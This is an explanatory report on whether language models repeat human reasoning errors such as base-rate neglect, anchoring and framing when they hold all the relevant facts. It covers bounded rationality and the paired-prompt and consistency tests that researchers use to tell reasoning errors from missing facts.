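# Do AI systems with human-like cognitive limits keep making reasoning errors when they hold all the relevant facts?

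## What does it mean to hold all the facts and still reason wrongly?

People sometimes get a question wrong because they lack a fact, but they can also have every relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. Psychologists have documented this second kind of error for half a century and found that different people often err in the same direction. Researchers now look for such errors in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The findings matter for how far people can rely on these systems for medical, legal or scientific judgement. They also matter for AI safety, because a system that reasons badly might be unable to carry out a dangerous plan, or might do harm by mistake.

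A reasoner has full information when every fact needed for the right answer is either in front of it or demonstrably in its memory. The rule for combining the facts counts as part of the reasoning, because otherwise almost any reasoning error would count as ignorance of some rule.

### A positive test result

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If someone with no known symptoms tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

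Picture 1,000 people taking the test. One has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, test positive too. That makes about 51 positive results, only one of which belongs to a sick person, so the chance is about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0196$$

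In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 medical students, junior doctors and senior physicians at Harvard almost exactly this question. According to NEJM CardioExchange's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011), 11 gave the right answer and 27 answered 95%.

*Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?* (Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus, 2024) reprints the original wording of the question in full. The question gives the prevalence and the false positive rate but not the proportion of true cases the test catches, so strictly one number was missing. Even so, 95% is wrong, because the answer is 1.96% if the test catches every true case and lower if it misses any.

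Later studies have found similar results. In an American repeat in 2014, 14 of 61 participants answered correctly. Valetopoulou and colleagues later repeated the study at a British hospital, where 10 of 60 got it right and 34 said 95%. The British team also typed the question into ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2023, which worked through the steps and reached the correct figure. By then the question had been in print for 45 years, so the chatbot may have been recalling a famous puzzle.

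The NEJM CardioExchange post suggests that people may answer 95% because they see no quick route to an answer and subtract 5 from 100. But the 5% is a share of healthy people, so the subtraction gives the share of healthy people who correctly test negative, while the question was about people who test positive. The post describes experiments by the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, who found that only 3 of 25 Stanford undergraduates solved the original version. When they restated it in counts of people ("out of every 1000 people who are perfectly healthy, 50..."), 19 of 25 did. The new version also stated that the test catches every case, so the change in format may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, performance remains poor overall. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, some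 of them medical professionals, failed to work out what a positive result meant.

Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel's November 2026 study, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, closes the gap in Casscells's wording by stating all three numbers as percentages. The researchers gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this type, and between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. Participants also rated their certainty from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted each rating as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The average was −0.73, so wrong answers outweighed right ones when weighted by certainty. Physicians did not do significantly better than students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but this is weak evidence because one group had 19 people and the other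 had 11.

### Four ways to go wrong

All of these people gave wrong answers, but "wrong" covers several different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | How it looks in the example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The doctor doesn't know how rare the disease is, assumes 1 person in 10, and correctly works out 69% | The true prevalence |
| Unused fact | The doctor has read "1 in 1,000" and could repeat it, but answers 95% and would have done so for any prevalence | A reminder that it matters |
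| Bad inference | The doctor multiplies 0.001 by 1 and answers 0.1%, which is the chance that a random person is ill and tests positive | A better method |
| Slip in execution | The doctor sets up the right sum, takes 5% of 999 to be about 5, and gets 1 in 6, or 17% | Checking the arithmetic |

More information corrects only the errors caused by a missing fact. In practice, the different kinds of error can be hard to tell apart, as the 95% answer shows. It could come from ignoring the prevalence or from what Hefter and colleagues describe as the inverse fallacy, which is confusing the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive is sick. Both errors produce a similar number, so the answer alone seldom identifies which one occurred, and separating them takes an experiment that changes one fact at a time. Hefter and colleagues hold that most errors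 on these problems arise in how people picture the task, before any calculation starts, which suggests that most are not slips.

The prevalence of a disease affects what a positive test means more than most people expect. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from Germany's public health institute, in which a rapid COVID test catches 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, someone who tests positive has a 2% chance of being infected. If 1,000 in 10,000 have it, the chance is 81.6%.

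### Heuristics and the classic biases

A heuristic is a shortcut that saves effort and is often right, but fails in predictable cases. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the founding paper of this line of research, gives the example of people judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works because distant things look hazier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day.

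Unlike careless mistakes, errors of this sort lean in a consistent direction. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct judgement, and is unrelated to social prejudice. Four such biases recur in the research on AI.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They then asked how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds should differ between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, but the answers were essentially the same. One sketch, of a man named Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and subjects in both conditions put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When they had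 no sketch, they correctly answered 70% and 30%. So these people had the base rate and knew how to use it, but ignored it once they had a description to read.

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number the person already has in mind. In the best-known demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guess was 25 for people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for people who had seen it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Their errors were partly due to ignorance, since they did not know the true figure. In a companion experiment, high school students had all the information they needed, but only five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. Those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those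 who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The answer is 40,320. The students did not have time to finish the calculation, and seem to have guessed upwards from the first few multiplications.

Framing occurs when a change in wording changes what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the first programme. A separate group of 155 read the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

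The conjunction fallacy is the judgement that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this is impossible, because every case in which both things are true is also a case in which the one is true. Their example is Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice. Respondents were asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount that 85% chose the feminist bank teller in one version. Some of them may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no error. Many of the classic puzzles are open to the same doubt, because the experimenter's standard assumes one reading of the question.

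Choosing a standard raises a further problem with machines. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models can look irrational because people judge them by measures other than the goals they were trained on. This is fair up to a point, since a system trained to continue text the way people write it might meet that goal by repeating the most common human mistake, such as answering 95% to the diagnosis question. But that answer would still be wrong, and it wouldn't help someone waiting for a diagnosis.

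### What a language model has in front of it

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text, one word fragment (a "token") at a time, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write out its working before it answers. Researchers measure how long the model thought by counting the tokens in that working, called thinking tokens. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching files or running code, to carry out a task.

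A model can hold a fact in its context, which is the text it has in front of it when it answers, or in what it learned in training. The test question states the prevalence, so a model given the question has that fact in context, just as a doctor reading it has the fact on the page. What the model learned in training corresponds loosely to what the doctor remembers from medical school.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports a small experiment on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by the time the paper appeared. The experimenters described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the one who had just performed surgery was the doctor. Both models came close to the answer that Bayes' rule gives, about as close as people do. When the experimenters first asked how often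 doctors and nurses perform surgery, Claude put the chance at 100% in all 210 sessions, but when they asked about surgery rates last, its median answer was 95%. In nearly every session the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes 100% the only consistent answer. It looks as though the model had the fact all along but used it reliably only after writing it down. People also showed an order effect, but a smaller one.

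### Human limits and machine limits

One argument for expecting machines to share human failings starts from the constraints on human thinking. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) identifies three: limited time, limited computation and limited communication. In this report, "human-like cognitive limits" means these three. Language models partly share the limit on computation and largely escape the other two.

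People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. A lifetime provides well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

Limited communication means that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and writing. Developers can copy what one machine has learned directly to another.

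People and models are most alike in their limits on computation. A person has one brain of fixed capacity and must use methods that fit within it. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. A computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers need about 50, but their method fits in a short booklet. The same need for compact methods leads people to use heuristics, which lead to errors. Theorists use the term "bounded rationality" for reasoning as well as limited time, memory and computation allow.

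A language model also has a finite context and can write only a limited amount of reasoning before it answers. Its operator can often raise these limits, which nobody can do for a brain. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of research mostly on models from 2025 and earlier, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) also report failures that resemble a shortage of working memory, the human capacity to hold and manipulate information over short periods. In some tests, earlier information disrupted a model's retrieval of later updates much more than it does in people. A model can therefore fail to use a fact that is in its context.

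Some machines face tighter limits than others. Griffiths suggests that a system that has to act alone, in real time and on many kinds of task would have the most in common with people. His example is a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth. An agent that works to a deadline faces milder limits.

A language model can pick up a human reasoning error without the limit that caused it in people. Griffiths expects systems without human limits to lack the traits that those limits produced, but this doesn't follow so easily for reasoning errors. Song and colleagues trace cognitive biases in language models to three sources: human text that already contains the errors, the models' design, and further training on the preferences of human raters who have biases of their own. More computation should help with errors caused by too little of it, but it may do little for errors that a model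 learned from its training text.

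## Why does having the facts not guarantee the right conclusion?

The high school students with five seconds to estimate a product had every number they needed, but they still had to do the multiplication.

Standard models of knowledge leave this step out. Logicians usually describe what someone knows in terms of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that fit what the person knows. A person knows a statement if it is true in every one of those worlds. Suppose Ann knows p, and also knows that p implies q. Then p is true in all of her worlds, so q is true in all of them too, and by definition Ann knows q. With K for "Ann knows", the rule is:

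$$Kp \wedge K(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow Kq$$

If Ann applies the rule repeatedly, she knows everything that follows from what she knows. She also knows every truth of logic, since these hold in all possible worlds. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether White can force a win. Similarly, a perfect Bayesian reasoner must give every logical truth a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove.

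For such a reasoner, full information would always be enough. No finite reasoner is like this, because drawing conclusions takes work.

### What inference costs

The diagnosis question involves whether the patient is ill and whether the test is positive. These two yes-or-no facts can combine in four ways. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so n facts have 2ⁿ. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, thirty have over a billion, and three hundred have about 2×10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

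The most direct way to do exact Bayesian inference is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of variable values that fit the evidence. Lieder (2017) points out in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that exact reasoning about one everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take more computation than a person can do in a lifetime.

Cleverer methods avoid listing every combination. If each fact depends directly on only a few others, the problem can often be split into small pieces. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems. Logic puzzles that set conditions on yes-or-no variables illustrate why. If a coin flip decides each variable, the probability that all the conditions hold is above zero exactly when the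 puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. As of late 2026, nobody had found a method that does this or proved that none exists.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating these probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. In the coin-flip puzzle, an estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the true value would be enough to tell whether the probability is zero, and therefore whether the puzzle has a solution.

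Both proofs apply to methods that must work on every problem, including the hardest ones. Many practical problems are much easier, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point to questions that no amount of computation can settle. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can determine this for every possible program.

### The best a limited reasoner can do

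If perfect reasoning is out of reach, a fairer standard is the best reasoning a given machine could manage. Russell and Subramanian defined this standard precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They contrast it with a chess program that always finds the right move eventually but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best move. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better on average:

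$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here "arg max" means "the option that gives the highest value". The options are all the programs l that machine M can run, and V is each program's average performance across the situations in **E**. Some program must have the highest V, so a machine can always meet this standard in principle, although finding that program may be very hard. Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.

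In a simpler case the machine picks one decision procedure from a list, and every second of delay costs a fixed amount c. If procedure i takes tᵢ seconds and its decisions are worth qᵢ on average, the best choice is the one with the highest value of

$$q_i - c\,t_i$$

A deadline can have the same effect as a penalty for each second used. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and jams if it hasn't chosen a bin before the next letter arrives. To illustrate the mathematics, they imagine three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With exactly 10 seconds available, the slowest procedure is best. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure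 finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A well-designed machine would therefore choose the 5-second procedure, even though it is less accurate, and would make some mistakes as a result.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same reasoning to people. In simplified form, they look for the strategy h that satisfies

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \big(\,\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result} \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of computing it} \mid h]\,\big)$$

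where 𝔼 means the average to expect. The cost covers the time and attention that the person could have spent on something else. The options include only strategies that a human brain can carry out.

Solving this equation before every decision would take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people can usually rely on a simple rule instead, because evolution and learning have already solved most of the problem. They also say it is too early to know how closely people match the ideal. In one line of research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and matched the ideal strategy about 55% of the time.

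### Anchoring as stopping early

The bias this approach explains in most detail is anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number already in mind. Americans asked to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from the figure they know, 100°C, and adjust downwards because the air is thinner. The true figure is roughly 70°C.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each round of thought removes a third of the remaining error, that each degree of error costs one point, and that each round costs four. After n rounds the total cost is

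$$30 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n + 4n$$

The first round removes 10 degrees of error, the second 6.7 and the third 4.4. A fourth would remove only 3 degrees, which is worth less than the four-point penalty for each round. The best policy is therefore to stop after three rounds, with an estimate of about 79°C. That estimate is too high, as it will be for anyone who starts from 100°C and follows the same policy. If the penalty were one point per round, the best policy would be to stop after six rounds, at about 73°C.

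Real people don't know how far away the right answer is. In Lieder's model, a person repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value seems more plausible. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the answer. But because each step takes time, the number of steps that works best on average is very small, so the answer still depends on the starting point. The idea goes back to *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012), which found that this kind of process gives reasonably accurate answers long before it is complete.

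If people trade accuracy against time, they should adjust less when delays are penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* with an online game in which players predicted when a commuter's bus would leave. Players saw the timetable, the time the commuter reached the stop and ten past departures. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost points for inaccuracy. The analysis covered 24 people.

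On average, players behaved as if they started from a delay of about seven and a half minutes and moved 41% of the way to the true figure. Penalizing time cut the adjustment from 51% to 31%, while penalizing errors raised it from 32% to 50%. The percentages probably exaggerate the bias, because the departure times were partly random and even an ideal player could not have predicted them exactly. The changes between conditions are better evidence, and they fit the theory. But the experiment used only two levels of each penalty, so it can't show whether people fine-tune their effort or just switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

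### Easy problems

These arguments establish that any reasoner with limited time will get some problems wrong, but they don't explain errors on easy problems. The diagnosis question has four combinations to consider, and a person with a pencil can solve it in a minute, so senior physicians cannot be getting it wrong because it takes too much computation.

The physician may not be trying hard enough, since a wrong answer to a researcher's question carries no penalty. Economists have often made this objection to laboratory studies of bias. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested it in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) by offering 600 of 1,236 university students in Nairobi a large sum of money for the right answer.

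Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two more on a different bias, with a bonus for a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each session to either a standard bonus of about $1.30 or a high bonus of about $130, which is more than the median student's monthly income. The laboratory has a strict rule against deceiving participants, so the students had good reason to believe the offer.

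The questions covered four biases. For base-rate neglect, students worked out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, or solved a similar problem about car accidents. In the mammogram problem, 1% of women have cancer, the test catches 80% of cases, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women, so the answer is about 7.8%. Another version of each problem gave the numbers as counts of cases, with a diagram.

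In the Wason selection task, a test of logic, students see four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown. They have to choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with an even number is green on the other side. The answer is 8 and brown, but many people choose green, which can't reveal a violation. An easier version asks which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

The remaining full-information questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people think of 10.

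| Task | Extra time at high pay | Correct at standard pay | Change at high pay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Card task, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
| Card task, under-age drinking | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 4 points on the percentage version of the base-rate problems, or more than 3 on the abstract card task. It could not rule out gains of up to 14 points on one of the other two tasks and 18 on the other. On four of the five tasks, most students still gave the wrong answer with a month's income at stake.

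The students did try harder, but it mostly didn't help. Across all the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues conclude that solving these problems mainly requires looking at them the right way, which is hard to achieve through effort alone. The exception fits this conclusion. A student who pauses over the bat-and-ball problem can add 10 and 110, get 120, and see that the tempting answer is wrong, while the base-rate problems offer no such easy check.

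Another possible explanation is that students didn't realize their answers were wrong. The high bonus added only 72 seconds per question on average, and nobody used all the time available. Students also rated their confidence in the base-rate answers at 5.3 out of 7, although most were wrong. Someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to keep working on it, even for a bigger bonus. Some of these students might have found the right method if they had known they needed one.

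High pay didn't reduce anchoring either, and Enke and colleagues say that this refutes Lieder's account. The bus experiment suggests otherwise. The results may differ because of what people knew. The students in Nairobi had to estimate quantities such as how many minutes light takes to reach Jupiter from the Sun, and many probably didn't know whether to adjust up or down from the anchor. Lieder cites earlier experiments in which rewards for accuracy increased adjustment only when people knew which direction to go. If that explains the result, the students partly lacked facts that they could not have worked out by thinking more.

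The base-rate and card results are harder for the theory to explain, because the students had all the facts. The theory may still account for them, because Lieder and Griffiths's formula covers only strategies that the brain can carry out. They give Bayes' rule as an example of something that isn't among the brain's basic operations. If a student has no method that works, paying the student more won't provide one. But a theorist could explain away any mistake by adding a suitable limit. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this risk and recommend measuring the limits independently, which they say remains difficult.

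### Are the biases mistakes at all?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many so-called biases are good strategies, and that experimenters misjudge them by applying the wrong standard or posing unnatural problems. In his view, people use simple rules that suit the environments they live in, and a simple rule can beat a complicated method that uses far more information.

In research on gambling choices, people choosing between several bets could click to see what each would pay under each outcome. One strategy is to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. Although this ignores most of the facts, Lieder and other researchers recovered the same strategy when they had a computer search for the best balance of reward and effort in low-stakes bets where one outcome was much more likely than the rest. A follow-up experiment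 found that people do use it for bets of that kind.

Gigerenzer has also argued that people reason better with counts than with percentages. The Nairobi results partly support this, since students did better on the version with counts, although the diagram may have helped too. Three quarters of them still got it wrong at standard pay. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar point in their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, arguing that judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases.

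His case is strongest when people have to predict something from limited and unreliable evidence. A complicated method can then fit accidents in the data as well as real patterns, so ignoring some of the data may improve the prediction. This advantage disappears with full information. For example, the prevalence of a disease is relevant information, and a doctor who ignores it saves a few seconds but answers 95% when the correct answer is 2%.

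Lieder and Griffiths propose redefining "cognitive bias" to cover only departures from the best use of limited resources. By that definition, someone who sensibly stops at an estimate of 79°C for the boiling point shows no bias. This is a reasonable way to judge the person, but the estimate is still wrong, which matters to anyone who needs the correct figure.

### Different machines, different errors

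Even if human biases were the best that human brains could do, a machine with different strengths would not have to share them. Russell and Subramanian define the best program relative to the machine that runs it and the situations it has to handle. A pocket calculator multiplies the numbers from 8 down to 1 instantly, so it gains nothing by guessing from the first few steps. A machine with a different weakness would need different shortcuts, and its errors might look strange to people.

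A system may also have failed to find its best program. Lieder and Griffiths expect evolution and learning to improve human strategies only where mistakes have had consequences. Similarly, if a language model's training never penalised a particular mistake, the model could keep making it on problems well within its computing power.

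## How can a reasoning error be told apart from a missing fact?

A doctor who answers 95% to the diagnosis question may have ignored the prevalence or never known it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The same problem arises with language models. An experimenter can address it with a paired-prompt test, giving the model two versions of a problem that contain the same relevant facts and differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. If the model lacks a fact, it lacks it in both versions, so the missing fact cannot explain a consistent difference between its answers.

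### Two versions of one problem

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such tests from pairs of templates, one pair for each of 30 biases. Both anchoring templates describe a manager who has to allocate a resource, and both offer eleven possible answers from 0% to 100%. The control template asks only which level the manager chooses. The treated template first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than an arbitrary percentage.

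The researchers then had GPT-4o fill the gaps in the templates to suit each of 200 management scenarios. In one, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets the budget for promoting a new service, and the arbitrary figure is 87%. Both versions contain the same details and differ only in the extra question. The model under test answers each version in a separate conversation. There are five variations for each combination of scenario and bias, so the 200 scenarios and 30 biases produce 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

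Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of these tests and scored them with a simple formula:

$$s = k \times \frac{\text{mean answer in treated version} - \text{mean answer in control version}}{n - 1}$$

Here n is the number of answer options, so the largest possible shift is n − 1, and s always lies between −1 and 1. The factor k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the direction expected of humans positive.

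Take an invented example on a 7-point scale. A manager has to decide what to do about a struggling project, where 1 means "certainly stop" and 7 means "certainly continue". The treated version adds that the manager personally approved the project two years ago. This changes nothing about its prospects but tends to make people carry on. A model answers each version ten times and averages 3.0 in the control version and 4.2 in the treated one. People would move up the scale, so k is 1:

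$$s = 1 \times \frac{4.2 - 3.0}{7 - 1} = 0.2$$

If the scale were reversed, the same change of mind would lower the number, so k would be −1 to compensate.

A treated average of 1.8 would give a score of −0.2. An irrelevant detail would still be changing the model's answer, but in the opposite direction from the human bias. Researchers therefore need to report sign and size separately. If a model scores 0.4 on half of a set of problems and −0.4 on the other half, its average score is zero, the same as for a model unaffected by irrelevant details, but the average size of its shifts is 0.4. In Kraishan's results, anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as the human bias, while framing shifted them in the opposite direction.

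The size of a score, ignoring its sign, can also mislead. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked its answers at random. Its average score was 0.00, as it should be, but the average size of its scores was 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 language models they tested. Two random picks rarely match, and every mismatch looks like bias when the sign is ignored. Averaging several answers before taking the difference, as Kraishan did, reduces this problem.

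Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan divides by n − 1. On a 7-point scale, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 for a shift between 1 and 2 but only 0.14 for a shift between 6 and 7. Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 for both.

The 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe older systems. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models. The average scores were 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and −0.42 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. The negative score means the models tended to prefer change. More capable models were not clearly less biased.

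Paired-prompt tests miss an error that a model makes on both versions of a question. For example, a model that wrongly answers 95% to both versions of a diagnosis question scores zero because its answers don't differ. To catch that error, the experimenter needs problems with a known answer.

### Supplying every fact

The cleanest method is to put every fact in the context and vary one of them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) introduces 24 new scenarios with the same structure as the diagnosis question. In one set, the test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. With base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the correct probabilities that a flagged case is a true one are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, respectively.

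Odds make it easier to see what a model did with the base rate. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. In this set, a positive result always multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. With b for the base rate and p for the right answer, taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + \log 9$$

On this scale, the answer should rise one for one with the base rate, giving a slope of 1. The slope is 0 if the model does not use the base rate. If the slope is 1 but every answer is too high, the model has used the base rate but overestimated how strong the evidence from a positive result is. Comparing the three answers can therefore distinguish an unused fact from a miscalculation.

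Facts that a model learned in training are harder to control. The experimenter first has to check that the model can state each one, and the check can change the result, as it did for Claude in Vitali and Banaji's hospital experiment. Running the check in a separate conversation avoids this.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the result of a calculation and for each of its parts, all in separate conversations. One problem gave a table of 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged some slowly and others fast, and had not chosen at random. The problem asked for the probability that a randomly picked battery, from whichever line, would keep more than 80% of its capacity if someone charged it slowly.

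| Production line | Share of all batteries | Charged slowly | Of those, kept capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 54% | 139 | 110 (79.1%) |
| Newer | 46% | 57 | 22 (38.6%) |

The right method weights each line's success rate by its share of all the batteries:

$$0.54 \times 0.791 + 0.46 \times 0.386 \approx 0.605$$

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, or 132 out of 196, which is the success rate among batteries that the technicians had in fact charged slowly. This figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. When Potash asked for the parts separately, the model gave every share and every success rate correctly, so it had all the facts but combined them incorrectly. Another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, made the same mistake about fast charging. This is an example of a pure reasoning error, but it isn't evidence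 that such errors are common, because these were the only clear failures in 70 comparisons of this type.

### Do the answers fit together?

Asking a model several related questions can also reveal errors without an answer key. The probabilities of related events must follow the rules of probability theory, so if a model's answers break those rules, at least one answer is wrong. A missing fact doesn't cause this kind of inconsistency. A doctor who wrongly thinks that one person in ten has the disease will get the diagnosis question wrong, but the doctor's answers can still be consistent with each other.

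Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked for the probability of each event, of both together and of at least one. The answers should satisfy

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

This check misses an important fault. Suppose a model pulls each of its estimates a fifth of the way towards 50%. Every estimate becomes 0.8 times what it should be, plus 0.1. In the sum above, the four extra 0.1s cancel out. They don't cancel in this one, which should also equal zero but comes to 0.1:

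$$P(A) + P(B \text{ but not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

Zhu and Griffiths found that in all four models, the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the total was from zero, as it is with people. Larger models did better, but none was fully consistent.

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody knows the right answer yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten of them. They measure inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a simulated market. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

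$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of about 0.01. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but the profit is nearly six times larger because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%.

In tests on models from 2024, the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and for some consistency checks the correlation exceeded 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to pass particular checks did not improve its accuracy or its results on other checks, so consistency seems to be a sign of good forecasting more than a cause of it.

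Potash's experiment gives a picture of models in late 2026. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each source's track record and explains how often careful and careless sources are right. From this, the chance that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful works out at 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it isn't, so the overall chance has to be

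$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure its own separate estimates implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were nearly exact on the simplest problems that stated every number. The gaps grew when a claim had several linked parts and the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. On those problems, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, was as large as the difference between 50% and 69% on the scale Potash used.

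A word like "usually" makes it harder to tell a missing fact from a reasoning error, because the model has to guess what number the word stands for. The consistency check still works, since a model that guesses badly will still be consistent if it keeps using the same guess. Inconsistency was also a useful warning sign, as answers with large inconsistencies were two to five times further from the truth than answers from the same model with small ones.

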